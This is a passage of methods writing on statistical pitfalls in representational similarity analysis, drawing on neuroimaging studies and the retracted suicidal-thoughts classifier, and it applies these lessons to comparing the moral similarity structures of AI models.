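The formula differs from an ordinary z-score, (x − mean)/s, because the mean and standard deviation of a small control group are only rough estimates. If individual scores have variance σ², the mean of n controls has variance σ²/n, and the difference between a new individual and that mean has variance σ² + σ²/n. The formula therefore divides by s√(1 + 1/n) instead of s. The wider tails of the t distribution allow for the error in estimating the standard deviation.

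Suppose a model's similarity structure correlates at 0.68, on average, with those of eight reference models. The reference models' own average correlations with one another have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Then

t = (0.68 − 0.80) / (0.05 × √1.125) = −2.26

With seven degrees of freedom, p is about 0.06, whereas the z-score of −2.4 would give p = 0.016. A researcher who used z-scores with only eight reference models would call about 11% of ordinary models unusual, instead of the intended 5%.

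More reference models make the same gap more convincing, as long as the mean and standard deviation stay the same:

| Reference models | t for a score of 0.68 | p | Score needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.08 | 0.17 | below 0.55 |
| 8 | −2.26 | 0.06 | below 0.67 |
| 25 | −2.35 | 0.03 | below 0.69 |

The test assumes that scores are normally distributed, but correlations near 1 aren't, because they can fall much further than they can rise. Liu and colleagues applied the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1. With it, the example gives a t of about −1.8 and a p of about 0.11. The eight reference scores also aren't quite independent, because each correlation between two reference models counts towards both models' scores. A p-value from eight models is therefore approximate, and the difference between 0.04 and 0.06 means little.

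Liu and colleagues checked the test by comparing each control with the other 24, as if that control were a patient. Only 6 of 375 comparisons were abnormal, fewer than the roughly 19 expected at a 5% threshold. Researchers can easily do the same with reference models. If the test flags several of them, either the group is too mixed or the test's assumptions are wrong.

The patients' results also show why the number of tests matters. Liu and colleagues studied brain regions that specialise in one category, such as words or faces, and measured how distinct each region's response to its own category was from its responses to the others. Three patients had at least one region outside the normal range, but only one did after correction for the number of regions. She had lost tissue on the left side, and three regions for words and language that are normally on the left had appeared on the right.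 Their responses to words were less distinct than those of controls. Someone who tests a model at 40 layers should likewise expect about two false alarms at the 5% level.

This patient's relocated word area responded normally when she was scanned at 13 but fell outside the normal range at 15. Two other patients stayed within the normal range in every scan, one across five scans and the other across three. A model can similarly change when its developer trains it further, so a normal result for one version doesn't show that the next version is normal.

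### Finding no difference doesn't show that two groups are the same

Some theories of dyslexia hold that the dyslexic brain is noisy, so that the same word evokes a different pattern of activity each time. In *Is there evidence for a noisy computation deficit in developmental dyslexia?* (2022), Tan, Chanoine and colleagues asked 20 dyslexic and 20 typical readers to read 34 words aloud 12 times each in a scanner. For each word, they built a dissimilarity matrix comparing the activity patterns from the 12 repetitions. If dyslexic brains are noisier, these patterns should be less alike in dyslexic readers.

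The dyslexic group read more slowly, but the matrices did not differ significantly in any region. Tan and colleagues are justified in reporting no evidence for the noise theory, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two groups are equally noisy.

With 20 people per group, a t-test detects a true difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time, and correcting for tests of several regions lowers that chance further. Even if the two averages had been identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from −0.64 to 0.64 standard deviations, so the data would have been compatible with a fairly large difference in either direction.

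Researchers often make the same mistake when they check the quality of their data. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in head motion or signal quality between five patients and 25 controls, and inferred that the data were equally good, but with five patients only a large difference would have been significant.

Faghel-Soubeyrand, Ramon and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding face recognition abilities in the human brain*, had a similar worry about 16 "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces. The super-recognisers' similarity structures matched those of computer vision models better than 17 typical people's did, perhaps only because their data were cleaner. The researchers reasoned that cleaner data would make the super-recognisers' matrices more alike than the typical people's, but they found no significant difference. With groups this small, though, they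 could have missed a real difference in noise. The super-recognisers might also have had cleaner data but structures that varied more from one person to the next, and the two effects would have cancelled out.

Equivalence testing deals with this problem by reversing the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, which sets a margin, and then tests whether the data rule out differences beyond it in either direction. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

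Tan's study was too small to pass an equivalence test with a margin of half a standard deviation. With 20 people per group, the 90% interval extends 0.53 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference, so it would extend beyond the margin even if that difference were zero. If the groups are truly identical, a study needs about 70 people in each to have an 80% chance of passing.

Suppose a developer updates a model and wants to show that the update did not change how it arranges moral acts. Over 12 wordings, the old version's average correlation with a reference group exceeds the new version's by 0.01, with a standard error of 0.008. The difference is not significant, and its 90% confidence interval runs from −0.004 to 0.024. The two versions would count as equivalent with a margin of 0.03 but not with a margin of 0.02. The developer therefore has to set the margin in advance,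 ideally knowing how large a change in similarity structure goes with a noticeable change in the model's answers.

Equivalence on an insensitive measure is also weak evidence that two models are alike. The invented models C and D differed on whether deceit at the office is acceptable, yet their distances correlated at 0.9998 and would pass almost any equivalence test.

Bayes factors are another way to support a null result. A Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection*, used them to compare nine people who had lost visual cortex on one side with 12 surgical patients whose visual cortex was intact and 21 people without surgery. They measured how well each person's dissimilarity matrix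 fitted three theoretical ones. The data were about 186 times more probable if the groups fitted equally well than if they didn't. This is better evidence of sameness than a large p-value, but a Bayes factor depends on how large a difference the alternative hypothesis predicts. If it predicts a huge difference, the Bayes factor will strongly favour the null even when there is a modest one.

The nine patients were still worse than controls at recognising faces and objects. Granovetter and colleagues conclude that normal recognition needs both hemispheres, even though the patients' remaining hemisphere represents images normally.

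### Reference groups for AI models

Researchers can use reference groups for models too, but they have more freedom in choosing one, and different groups are useful for different questions. Comparing a model with copies trained from other seeds shows whether its training run turned out oddly, while comparing it with models from other developers shows whether it is unusual for the industry. If the models differ in ability, the comparison may measure ability instead of values. Ntoumanis and Papadelis found a similar weakness in the autism studies, many of which did not properly account for IQ differences between the groups.

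A reference group of closely related models makes other models look abnormal. Eight versions of one model provide little more information about normal variation among models than one version does. If the eight reference models in the example were versions of one model, their scores might have a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.05. The suspect model's t would then be −5.7, even if it were a normal model from a different company.

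To find out whether a training method changes models' values, researchers should compare models trained with it and models trained without it to the same reference models, which should belong to neither group. If they only measure how alike the models within each group are, a few outliers may make a whole group look different, as Byrge and colleagues found.

Researchers should also look at each model before averaging. If a new method leaves 12 models unchanged and badly disturbs five, the average will look like a mild effect on all 17, even though none was mildly affected. This matters in practice because developers release individual models. Researchers should then study the five outliers further, as Byrge and colleagues did when they tested what their five outlying participants understood.

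When a model does match the reference group poorly, the next step is to separate a consistent difference from an unstable one. Byrge and colleagues could do this only for people who sat through the first half of the episode again. For a model, the researcher rewords the prompts and compares the results, as in the rule for repeated measurements of the same model. Three patterns are worth telling apart:

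| Agrees with itself across wordings | Agrees with others in its group | Agrees with the reference group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The group shares an unusual structure |
| Yes | No | No | The model has an unusual structure of its own |
| No | No | No | The structure is too unstable to describe |

Hasson and colleagues looked for the first pattern and found the second. Byrge's five fit the third.

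The attenuation formula shows how low instability alone would push a model's agreement with the reference group. If the model scores no lower than that, there is no evidence that its underlying structure is unusual. The instability may still matter, since the people with unstable responses in Byrge's study were also the ones who misunderstood the characters' motives.

Researchers can also check whether the instability is specific to morality. Byrge and colleagues found a similar unevenness in their five participants, whose early sensory areas were less affected than their higher networks. If a model arranges furniture or animals consistently across wordings but arranges moral acts inconsistently, its instability has something to do with morality. If it is unstable on everything, it probably just handles rewording badly.

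## Studies that relate pairs of people to shared traits

Many traits vary by degree and don't divide people into patients and controls. Researchers who study political views or generosity often compare every pair of people in a sample to test whether people who are alike in the trait also have similar brain responses. Researchers could run the same test on AI models, using how strictly each model condemns lying as the trait.

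### Inter-subject RSA step by step

Inter-subject RSA treats people much as ordinary RSA treats stimuli:

1. Measure the trait in each person and calculate how far apart every two people are. This gives a matrix with the people along both edges.
2. Calculate how similar each pair's brain responses are in a given region, which gives a second matrix. The score can be an inter-subject correlation during a film, a correlation between two activity patterns, or a correlation between two people's dissimilarity matrices.
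3. Correlate the two matrices, often by rank, using each pair once.
4. Test whether chance could produce a correlation this strong.

The way a researcher fills in the trait matrix expresses a hypothesis about which people respond alike. Using the difference between two people's scores assumes that people with similar scores respond alike, wherever they are on the scale. If only people at one end of the scale respond alike, the pair's average score is a better predictor. For example, chess experts might all notice the same threat on a board, while each beginner misses it in a different way.

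Suppose four people score 1, 2, 8 and 9 for expertise, and their brain responses correlate as follows:

| Scores of the pair | Difference | Average | Similarity of brain responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 8 | 7 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 9 | 8 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.21 |
| 2 and 9 | 7 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.40 |

Two people's brain similarity correlates at only −0.15 with the difference in their scores but at 0.99 with their average score. A researcher who tested only the difference would probably conclude that expertise was unrelated to these responses.

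Noise can produce the same pattern if low scorers have less reliable data. Restless people have less reliable data, as do AI models that are sensitive to wording. Researchers should therefore check how reliable each person's or model's data are before they interpret this pattern.

### Moral strategies in a trust game

van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, studied people who made the same choice for different moral reasons. In the scanner, 57 students played 80 rounds of a game. In each round an anonymous investor could send the student up to ten tokens. The investor believed that the experimenter would multiply the tokens by four, but the real multiplier was two, four or six, and only the student knew which. The student then decided how many tokens to give back.

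If the investor sends all ten tokens, three moral strategies lead to these repayments:

| Multiplier | Tokens the student receives | Guilt-averse | Inequity-averse | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

A guilt-averse player returns what the investor expects, which is half of 40. An inequity-averse player splits the real total evenly. An opportunist follows whichever of these two rules lets them keep more money. A greedy player keeps everything.

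van Baar and colleagues assumed that each player chooses the repayment with the highest utility:

U = θ × payoff − (1 − θ) × min(guilt + φ, inequity − φ)

The payoff is the share of tokens the player keeps. Guilt is the squared shortfall from what the investor expects, and inequity is the squared departure from an even split, both as proportions. The parameter θ measures greed. When φ is zero, only the smaller of guilt and inequity counts, which produces opportunism. A negative φ favours the guilt rule, and a positive φ favours the equality rule. The model predicted choices held out from the fitting (an average r² of 0.86), so most players evidently kept to one strategy.

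Each player's fitted θ and φ give a point on a plane, and the distance between two players' points measures how much their strategies differ. The brain matrix compares players' activity patterns from the moment of decision in rounds with a multiplier of four, where the three moral strategies lead to the same repayment. In 27 of 200 brain regions, players with similar strategies had significantly more similar patterns.

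This is probably the closest human parallel to two AI models that give the same answers for different reasons. But the control for behaviour was incomplete. Seven of the players, who appear in 371 of the 1,596 pairs, were greedy and repaid less than the others even in these rounds. Greed can also dominate the distances, because θ ranges from 0 to 0.5 but φ only from −0.1 to 0.1. Some of the 27 regions may therefore reflect how much people repaid.

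A follow-up analysis excluded the greedy players and tested for patterns shared only by players with the same strategy. It found such patterns for all three remaining strategies, but only five players were guilt-averse. The test randomly reverses the signs of the players' scores, and five scores allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the lowest valid p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. That is too high to remain significant after correction for 27 regions.

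The 21 opportunists provide better evidence, because their data were not used to define the guilt and inequity patterns. In 19 of them, brain activity was closer to the guilt-averse pattern when the multiplier was six and closer to the inequity-averse pattern when it was two, in line with their choices. The average shift was small (0.077 on the correlation scale) and might partly reflect the repayments themselves, which differ between strategies in those rounds.

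Researchers could use the same design with AI models. They would first give the models prompts on which the principles conflict, to see which principle each one follows. They would then compare the models' activations on prompts where all the principles give the same answer.

### Political views

de Bruin, van Baar and colleagues (2023), in *Shared neural representations and temporal segmentation of political content predict ideological similarity*, compared people's whole similarity structures, as a study of AI models would. The study recruited 44 Americans, half liberal and half conservative. They read single words such as "immigration" in the scanner and later arranged 30 political words on a screen by meaning. People with similar politics arranged the words more similarly, with a regression coefficient of 0.094.

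For the brain data, the researchers computed cross-validated distances between words in the same category, then correlated these distances for each pair of people. In the striatum, which helps the brain assign value to things, people with similar politics had more similar structures for words about immigration (coefficient 0.071) and about America (0.105). In the temporoparietal junction, which helps people take others' perspectives, the coefficient for words about America was 0.130. With four regions and at least four categories of words, about one result would reach the 5% level by chance alone. The immigration result (p = 0.041) could easily be due to chance, but the strongest result (p < 0.001) probably isn't.

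The same people also watched a news report on abortion and part of the 2016 vice-presidential debate. Those with similar patterns for immigration words had more synchronised activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, while the candidates argued about immigration. A similar link appeared in the striatum between abortion words and the abortion report, but not between police words and the debate about policing. These links make it less likely that the differences were specific to one list of words.

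de Bruin and FeldmanHall (2025), in *Politically Extreme Individuals Exhibit Similar Neural Processing Despite Ideological Differences*, used the debate recordings to ask whether extreme people respond alike even when they disagree. A person's extremity was their distance from the centre of a 100-point scale, so a liberal at 5 and a conservative at 95 both scored 45. The similarity of a pair was 50 minus the difference between their extremity scores. That liberal and conservative would get the maximum of 50, but so would two moderates. The analysis therefore also included the pair's combined extremity, which is high for the extremists and low for the moderates.

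Pairs who shared an extreme outlook had more synchronised activity around the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in understanding other people, even when they were on opposite political sides. But the final sample of 41 people included nobody within 13 points of the centre, so it provides little evidence about moderates. The hypothesis also came years after the scans, partly from watching political events in 2023. The two political papers draw on the same group of volunteers, so their results aren't independent evidence.

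Other evidence that brain responses track an individual's politics is weak. *Polarized neural responses to political narratives are sensitive to small variations* (2025) studied 40 people in Finland, most of whom supported immigration to some degree. Brain responses differed between the more and less supportive groups, but no correlation between an individual's neural polarisation and their stated attitudes remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation was −0.317 (uncorrected p = 0.046).

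### Why 190 pairs are still 20 people

Suppose a study has ten liberals and ten conservatives, and a brain region responds to a speech in one of two ways, A or B. Eight liberals and two conservatives are type A, and the rest are type B. Comparing the 20 people directly gives p = 0.023.

The same 20 people form 190 pairs. Of the 90 pairs with the same politics, 58 share a brain type, compared with 32 of the 100 pairs with different politics. If the pairs were independent observations, the p-value would be about 0.00001. But the pairs add no information beyond the politics and brain types of the 20 people, which determine all 190.

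This false confidence matters most when researchers search many brain regions with a strict threshold. If politics and brain type were unrelated, a split at least as uneven as this one would occur in 2.3% of regions. A test that treated pairs as independent would give each of those regions a p-value below 0.00025, the threshold that van Baar and colleagues used to correct for testing 200 regions. A search of 200 regions would then produce about five false positives on average, instead of the intended 0.05. Real brain responses rarely fall into two clean types, so the error is probably smaller in practice.

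**The Mantel test** avoids the problem by shuffling people instead of pairs, much as ordinary RSA shuffles stimulus labels. The researcher reorders the rows and columns of one matrix in the same way, so that everyone keeps their own distances but is matched with somebody else's trait. In the example, the p-value is 0.023, the same as for the direct comparison of 20 people.

The test assumes that, if the trait and the brain responses are unrelated, any person's trait could equally have belonged to anyone else. This fails if the sample includes siblings, or if two scanners were used and the people scanned on each were recruited from different groups. The basic test also can't separate politics from age if the conservatives in a sample are older.

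Researchers disagree about how strict the significance test should be. Van Baar and colleagues describe shuffling "the order of the observations" in one matrix, which could mean either people or pairs, and they count the 1,596 pairs as observations when they discuss statistical power. Luke Chang, a co-author of that study, warns in an online tutorial that simple shuffling can give overly optimistic p-values, but he considers the Mantel test too conservative for small samples and calls the choice between them an open question.

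**Mixed-effects models** offer another approach, which both political studies used. For people i and j, the model is

brain similarity = a + b × trait similarity + u_i + u_j + e_ij

Here u_i is person i's general tendency to resemble others, and e_ij is what remains for that pair. A restless person who matches nobody gets a low u, so the model doesn't count their 19 low scores as 19 separate findings. The model can also include other variables, such as differences in age.

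But the model assumes that the e_ij are independent, and they often aren't. In the example, everyone shares a brain type with exactly nine others. Nobody resembles people in general more than anyone else does, so every u is zero, and the model gives nearly the same tiny p-value as a test that treats the pairs as independent. This may matter in practice. In de Bruin and colleagues' study of only 44 people, the main tests had between 576 and 804 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations behind an estimate.

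The safest course is probably to estimate the effect with a mixed-effects model, then get the p-value by shuffling people and refitting the model after each shuffle.

De Bruin and FeldmanHall caution that effect sizes for pairs can also mislead. In the example, politics and brain type correlate at 0.6 across the 20 people, but shared politics and shared brain type correlate at only 0.32 across the pairs, close to the square of 0.6. A coefficient of 0.130 across pairs might therefore reflect a moderate relation across people.

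### Different films give different answers

Most of these studies use only one film or one set of words. Leipold, Rao and colleagues tested whether the results depend on the film in *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* (2026). They ran inter-subject RSA separately for each film in three datasets, which together covered 318 people and 36 films.

| People | Films | Trait | Average correlation between the maps of different films |
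|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 8 animated shorts | How people think of unfamiliar objects | 0.01 |
| 178 | 14 clips | Personality | 0.05 |
| 28 | 14 short films | Personality | 0.10 |

People in the first dataset had rated invented objects on 29 features, such as how pointed or human each object was. Leipold and colleagues chose films that included the kinds of things the objects reminded people of, and expected people who gave similar ratings to respond similarly to the films. For each film, they mapped how strongly similarity in ratings was associated with similarity in responses in each of 210 brain regions.

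The correlations between the maps were near zero. They were calculated from the complete maps, so they don't depend on the significance threshold. One film gave significant results in seven regions and another in none. Only one region was significant for more than one of the eight films.

Personality results were somewhat more consistent. In the second dataset, two regions were significant for five of the 14 clips, and in the third, one region was significant for seven of the 14 films. But the number of significant regions in the second dataset ranged from one to more than 30, depending on the clip.

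Inter-subject correlation also varied between films, especially in the regions where it was strongest. To test this, Leipold and colleagues divided the 112 people into 56 pairs, so that each person appeared only once, and repeated the test with 1,000 different pairings. This simple method avoids dependent pairs, but each test uses only 56 of the 6,216 possible pairs.

In a model that pooled the eight films in the first dataset, the effect held on average in three regions: the posterior inferior temporal gyrus on both sides of the brain, and the right posterior superior temporal sulcus. Leipold and colleagues stress that these are averages over the films, so the effect could be absent for some of them. Eight films are also too few to estimate precisely how much the effect varies. The right posterior superior temporal sulcus was one of the two regions that recurred for five clips in the second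 dataset, which modestly supports the result for that region, although the trait in the second dataset was personality.

Leipold and colleagues conclude that links between brain and behaviour can depend strongly on the film. But if the maps were unreliable, maps from different films would also correlate near zero, even if the true effect were the same for every film. To check this, one could split the people in half, make a map from the same film in each half, and see whether those maps agree better than maps from different films do. The study's eight control analyses did not include this check. Mixed-effects models that don't fully account for the dependence between pairs could also add false positives in different regions for different films. Under any of these explanations, a map from one film is a poor guide to the map from another.

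### Generalising to new people and new stimuli at once

Researchers usually want conclusions about films or moral dilemmas in general, so the stimuli are a sample, just as the people are. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) simulated what happens when researchers ignore this. Schütt and colleagues built two models of the brain that predicted similarity structure equally well over 1,000 stimuli, drew a smaller set of stimuli for each simulated study, and tested which model was better. Tests that allowed only for variation between people produced a false winner more often as the number of people grew, reaching 60% with 40 people.

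Adding people makes this error worse because it gives a more precise estimate of how the two models perform on these particular stimuli. One model nearly always fits a small set of stimuli slightly better by chance, and with enough people that difference becomes statistically significant.

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the study. The researcher draws a new sample of people from the original one, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. Researchers can resample stimuli in the same way. If a stimulus is drawn more than once, the distance between its copies is zero in every matrix, so Schütt and colleagues leave those entries out.

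A two-factor bootstrap resamples people and stimuli together. Let P be the variance in the result due to the choice of people, S the variance due to the choice of stimuli, and N the variance due to noise. The true variance is P + S + N, but the simple two-factor bootstrap counts the noise three times. Different people's data contain different noise, so resampling people alone gives P + N. Resampling stimuli alone gives S + N for the same reason. Resampling both includes each of these, plus another N because it also reshuffles the combinations of person and stimulus:

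(P + N) + (S + N) + N = P + S + 3N

Schütt and colleagues correct this by running all three bootstraps and combining them:

corrected variance = 2 × (people only + stimuli only) − both

For example, if P is 4, S is 9 and N is 2, the true variance is 15. The single-factor bootstraps give 6 and 11, the two-factor bootstrap gives 19, and the corrected value is 2 × (6 + 11) − 19 = 15. Chance errors in these three estimates could make the corrected value too small or even negative. The method therefore keeps it between the larger single-factor estimate and the two-factor estimate. The exact formula also adjusts for small samples.

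The uncorrected version can miss real effects, but it doesn't produce too many false positives. If nearly all the variation is noise, its standard error is about 73% too large (√3 ≈ 1.73).

Small samples also cause a problem for one common form of the bootstrap, in which the p-value comes directly from the resampled results. If five people's matrices all correlate positively with a model's, every resampled average is positive too, so the result looks significant at any threshold. Schütt and colleagues instead use the bootstrap variance in a t-test, with degrees of freedom one less than the number of people or stimuli, whichever is smaller.

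### Prompts as a sample

A study of AI models needs the same correction. Repeated measurements of a fixed model on a fixed prompt contain no noise, but N also includes quirks in how one individual responds to one stimulus. If one model misinterprets a story that other models interpret correctly, that error counts towards N.

Suppose a researcher averages a score over M models and Q prompts. The variance of that average is

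V_models/M + V_prompts/Q + V_combinations/(M × Q)

If all three variances are 1, the variance of the estimate is 0.181 with 20 models and eight prompts. Doubling the number of models lowers it to 0.153, but doubling the number of prompts lowers it to 0.116. Studies with many models and few prompts are therefore often less precise than they look. With 40 models and eight prompts, the t-test has only seven degrees of freedom.

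A researcher who treats prompts as a sample also needs to say what population they represent. To study honesty at work, for example, a researcher could list many kinds of situation, draw some at random, and write several prompts for each. Prompts from one template aren't independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole templates. If the result is a map, such as a profile across layers, the researcher should compare profiles from separate sets of prompts, as Leipold and colleagues did with films. The researcher should also check how well profiles agree within one set.

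When the data are pairs of models, the bootstrap will sometimes draw the same model twice. A model's similarity to itself is always perfect, so the analysis has to leave out pairs of a model with itself, just as Schütt and colleagues leave out the distance between a stimulus and itself.

### Models as relatives

Leipold and colleagues cite a study in which sisters' brain responses to a film were more similar than those of friends. Because of such similarities, a sample of 20 people from four families would be less informative than one of 20 unrelated people. Collections of AI models often have the same problem. One developer releases several sizes of a model trained on the same data, other people adapt a published base model, and small models are trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Related models tend to inherit both their values and their similarity structure, so the two can correlate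 across pairs of models even if there is no direct link between them.

When n models come in families of m, and scores within a family correlate at ρ, an average over all of them is only as precise as an average over this many independent models:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 20 models in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within families, this is 20/4.2, or about five.

Leaving out the 40 within-family pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining 150 pairs come from only six combinations of families, with 25 similar pairs in each.

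The right way to permute depends on where the trait varies:

- **Within families.** Suppose each family contains some models trained to be blunt and some trained to be tactful. The researcher can shuffle these labels among the members of each family, which keeps all family resemblances intact. If each of four families has two blunt models and three tactful ones, there are 10 ways to assign the labels within a family and 10⁴ = 10,000 ways overall.
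- **Only between families.** If every member of a family has the trait or none does, the researcher has to move whole families. With four families, two of which have the trait, there are only three distinct ways to divide them into two pairs, because swapping the two labels leaves the matrix of same and different pairs unchanged. The lowest possible p-value is then 1/3, even with 20 models. At least seven families are necessary to get below 0.05.

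The Mantel test can't simply swap families of different sizes. The researcher can average the similarities for each pair of families to get a smaller matrix with one row per family, and run the test on that.

A mixed-effects model can include a term for each combination of families, besides the terms for individual models:

similarity = a + b × trait similarity + u_i + u_j + v_FG + e_ij

F and G are the families of models i and j, which can be the same family, and v_FG is how alike models from those two families generally are. These terms account for inherited resemblance, but four families provide only ten of them, too few to estimate their spread well. Leipold and colleagues had the same difficulty with eight films. Shuffling by family is a useful check on the statistical model's p-values.

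Families can also overlap. DeepSeek has released models that began as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama and then learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. A cautious researcher would treat all models connected by such links as one family, although this could leave very few families. A less drastic option is to run the analysis twice, grouping models first by the model they began as and then by the model whose outputs they learned from, and to trust only results that hold both times. For closed models, whose developers rarely disclose their training data, the developer's name may be the best available guide to which models are related.

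Independence matters for claims about models in general or about what makes their values differ, but not for describing 20 particular models. For the broader claims, it is better to train several unrelated base models towards each of the values in question, so that shared ancestry no longer predicts shared values.

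## Reanalyses and retractions: selection on the test data and small samples

A study can use unrelated people and a valid significance test and still produce a worthless result if the researchers chose what to compare using data from the same people they then tested. This happened in a widely reported attempt to detect suicidal thoughts from brain scans.

### The suicidal-thoughts classifier

In 2017, a team led by Marcel Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that brain responses to single words could identify young adults with suicidal thoughts. Volunteers read 30 words in the scanner, six times each. Ten words were related to suicide, such as "death" and "funeral", ten were positive, such as "carefree", and ten were negative, such as "cruelty". The volunteers were 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 17 controls, and a classifier assigned 31 of the 34 (91%) to the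 correct group.

The team used leave-one-out cross-validation. It trained a classifier on 33 people, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until everyone had been left out once, so no classifier was tested on a person whose data had trained it.

But the classifier used only six of the 30 words ("death", "cruelty", "trouble", "carefree", "good" and "praise") and five of about 25 brain regions. The team had chosen the words with a stepwise search, starting with the word that best separated the groups and repeatedly adding the word that helped most, until another word would have lowered the accuracy. It chose the regions in a similar way.

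Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to 'predict' suicidal ideation*, argue that this search must have used all 34 people. Suppose one of the controls, Anna, responds oddly to "gloom", so the classifier mistakes her for a patient and the search rejects the word. When Anna is later left out for testing, the classifier hasn't trained on her, but her data has already influenced which words it uses. There are about 32 billion ways to pick six words from 30 and five regions from 25, so the search could easily find a combination that happens to fit these 34 people.

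The team never shared the exact code for the selection, so Verstynen and Kording had to infer the procedure from the published description. They then reran the classifier with different words and regions:

| Words and regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The six words and five regions from the 2017 paper | 91% |
| All words, the five chosen regions | 59% |
| The six chosen words, all regions | 65% |
| All words, all regions | 41% |
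| Words and regions from Verstynen and Kording's own stepwise search | 32% |

Only the analysis with all words and all regions avoids the problem. Its 41% is 14 people out of 34, a result that coin tosses would match or do worse than about 20% of the time. Even the 65%, which still benefits from the chosen words, is only 22 people, and coin tosses would give at least that many about 6% of the time.

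The table alone doesn't prove that the 91% was spurious, because adding 24 uninformative words to six informative ones could also have lowered the accuracy. The 32% is harder to interpret, because Verstynen and Kording's search also used everyone's data, as they acknowledge. It selected one word ("vitality") and two regions, only one of which was in the original set. Their result shows that a standard search doesn't recover the published features, but not how accurate the classifier would have been if its features had been chosen without the test data.

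Just's team had also trained the classifier on about half of the people and tested it on the other half. This gave 76% accuracy, but the team used the same six words, which it had chosen using data from both halves. It also tried the classifier on 21 people with suicidal thoughts whom it had left out of the main analysis because their data were poor, and the classifier identified 17 of them. This is better evidence, since these people's data apparently played no part in the selection. But Dukart, Weis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards increasing the clinical applicability of machine learning biomarkers in psychiatry* that the team did not test the 24 controls it had left out. A classifier that labels most people with poor data as suicidal would get most of the 21 right and most of those 24 wrong.

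Dukart and colleagues also varied six technical settings, such as the minimum size of a region. The original value of each gave the highest accuracy, and small changes often lowered accuracy a lot. This could have happened without anyone trying the alternatives, because words and regions picked by a search under one group of settings tend to do worse under any other.

### The defence and the retraction

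The team first defended its method in 2018, after a letter questioned whether the results would hold for other populations. In *Reply to 'Neural signatures to emotion-related word stimuli may vary'*, Just and colleagues denied that they had arrived at the classifier by trial and error, and said they had fixed the stimuli, the type of classifier and the analysis parameters beforehand. But they added that they had determined the most discriminating words "a posteriori", meaning after seeing the data. This step, which they evidently regarded as a detail of the method, later led to the paper's retraction.

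Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* reports that Verstynen came back to the paper in 2020 while looking for examples for a data science course, and suspected that information about the test participants had leaked into the model. Kording tried to reproduce the results and couldn't. He wrote to the authors that April, and he and Verstynen sent their critique to the journal that summer. It appeared in 2023, together with a retraction. In their *Retraction Note*, Just, Pan and colleagues (2023) explained that the stepwise method had overestimated the accuracy because it had tuned the classifier's features to that particular dataset. All seven authors agreed to the retraction.

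Simon Eickhoff, a co-author of the 2021 critique, told Retraction Watch that he would have preferred to keep the paper online beside the two critiques. He saw no fundamental difference between his objections and the later ones, and the timing of the retraction puzzled him. His view has some merit, because the error was common and readers can learn more from it if they can read the argument itself. But a clinician might read the 91% and miss the critiques.

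*Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger study. According to Dolan's *How "mindreading" AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (2026), it compared 89 people with suicidal thoughts and 65 controls, after excluding 77 others whose minds had wandered, and its accuracy was about 57 to 61%. Labelling everyone as suicidal would have been right 58% of the time, so the result means little unless the analysis weighted the two groups equally. Dolan doesn't say whether it did.

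The new classifier did better than chance only with suicide-related words, yet five of the six words chosen in 2017 were positive or negative. The original search seems to have mostly picked up noise, although the two studies aren't strictly comparable because the new analysis concentrated on brain regions linked to thinking about oneself.

### Picking the best of many noisy features

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call this kind of error circular analysis, or double dipping, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. A researcher uses the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, so noise that influenced the selection also counts as evidence.

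A simulation with pure noise shows how large the effect can be. Take 34 people in two groups of 17 and a set of candidate features, each of which assigns every person to a group by tossing a coin. The researcher tries all the features and reports the best one. The typical (median) result follows from the binomial distribution:

| Features tried | Best feature's accuracy on the 34 people | Its accuracy on new people |
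|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 50% |

Combining features inflates the accuracy further. The best five of 100 such features are each right about 68% of the time, and they make their mistakes on different people, so a majority vote of the five is right for about 81% of the 34 people. A stepwise search would usually raise that figure more, because it looks for features that correct each other's mistakes.

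Kriegeskorte and colleagues found the same problem in a realistic analysis. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgment with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy was just as high when they replaced the recordings with random numbers.

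They then selected the voxels without using the test runs. Accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and for the kind of judgment. Accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75%, so that finding was real, although the circular analysis had exaggerated it. Nobody could have told the real finding from the false one from the original scores.

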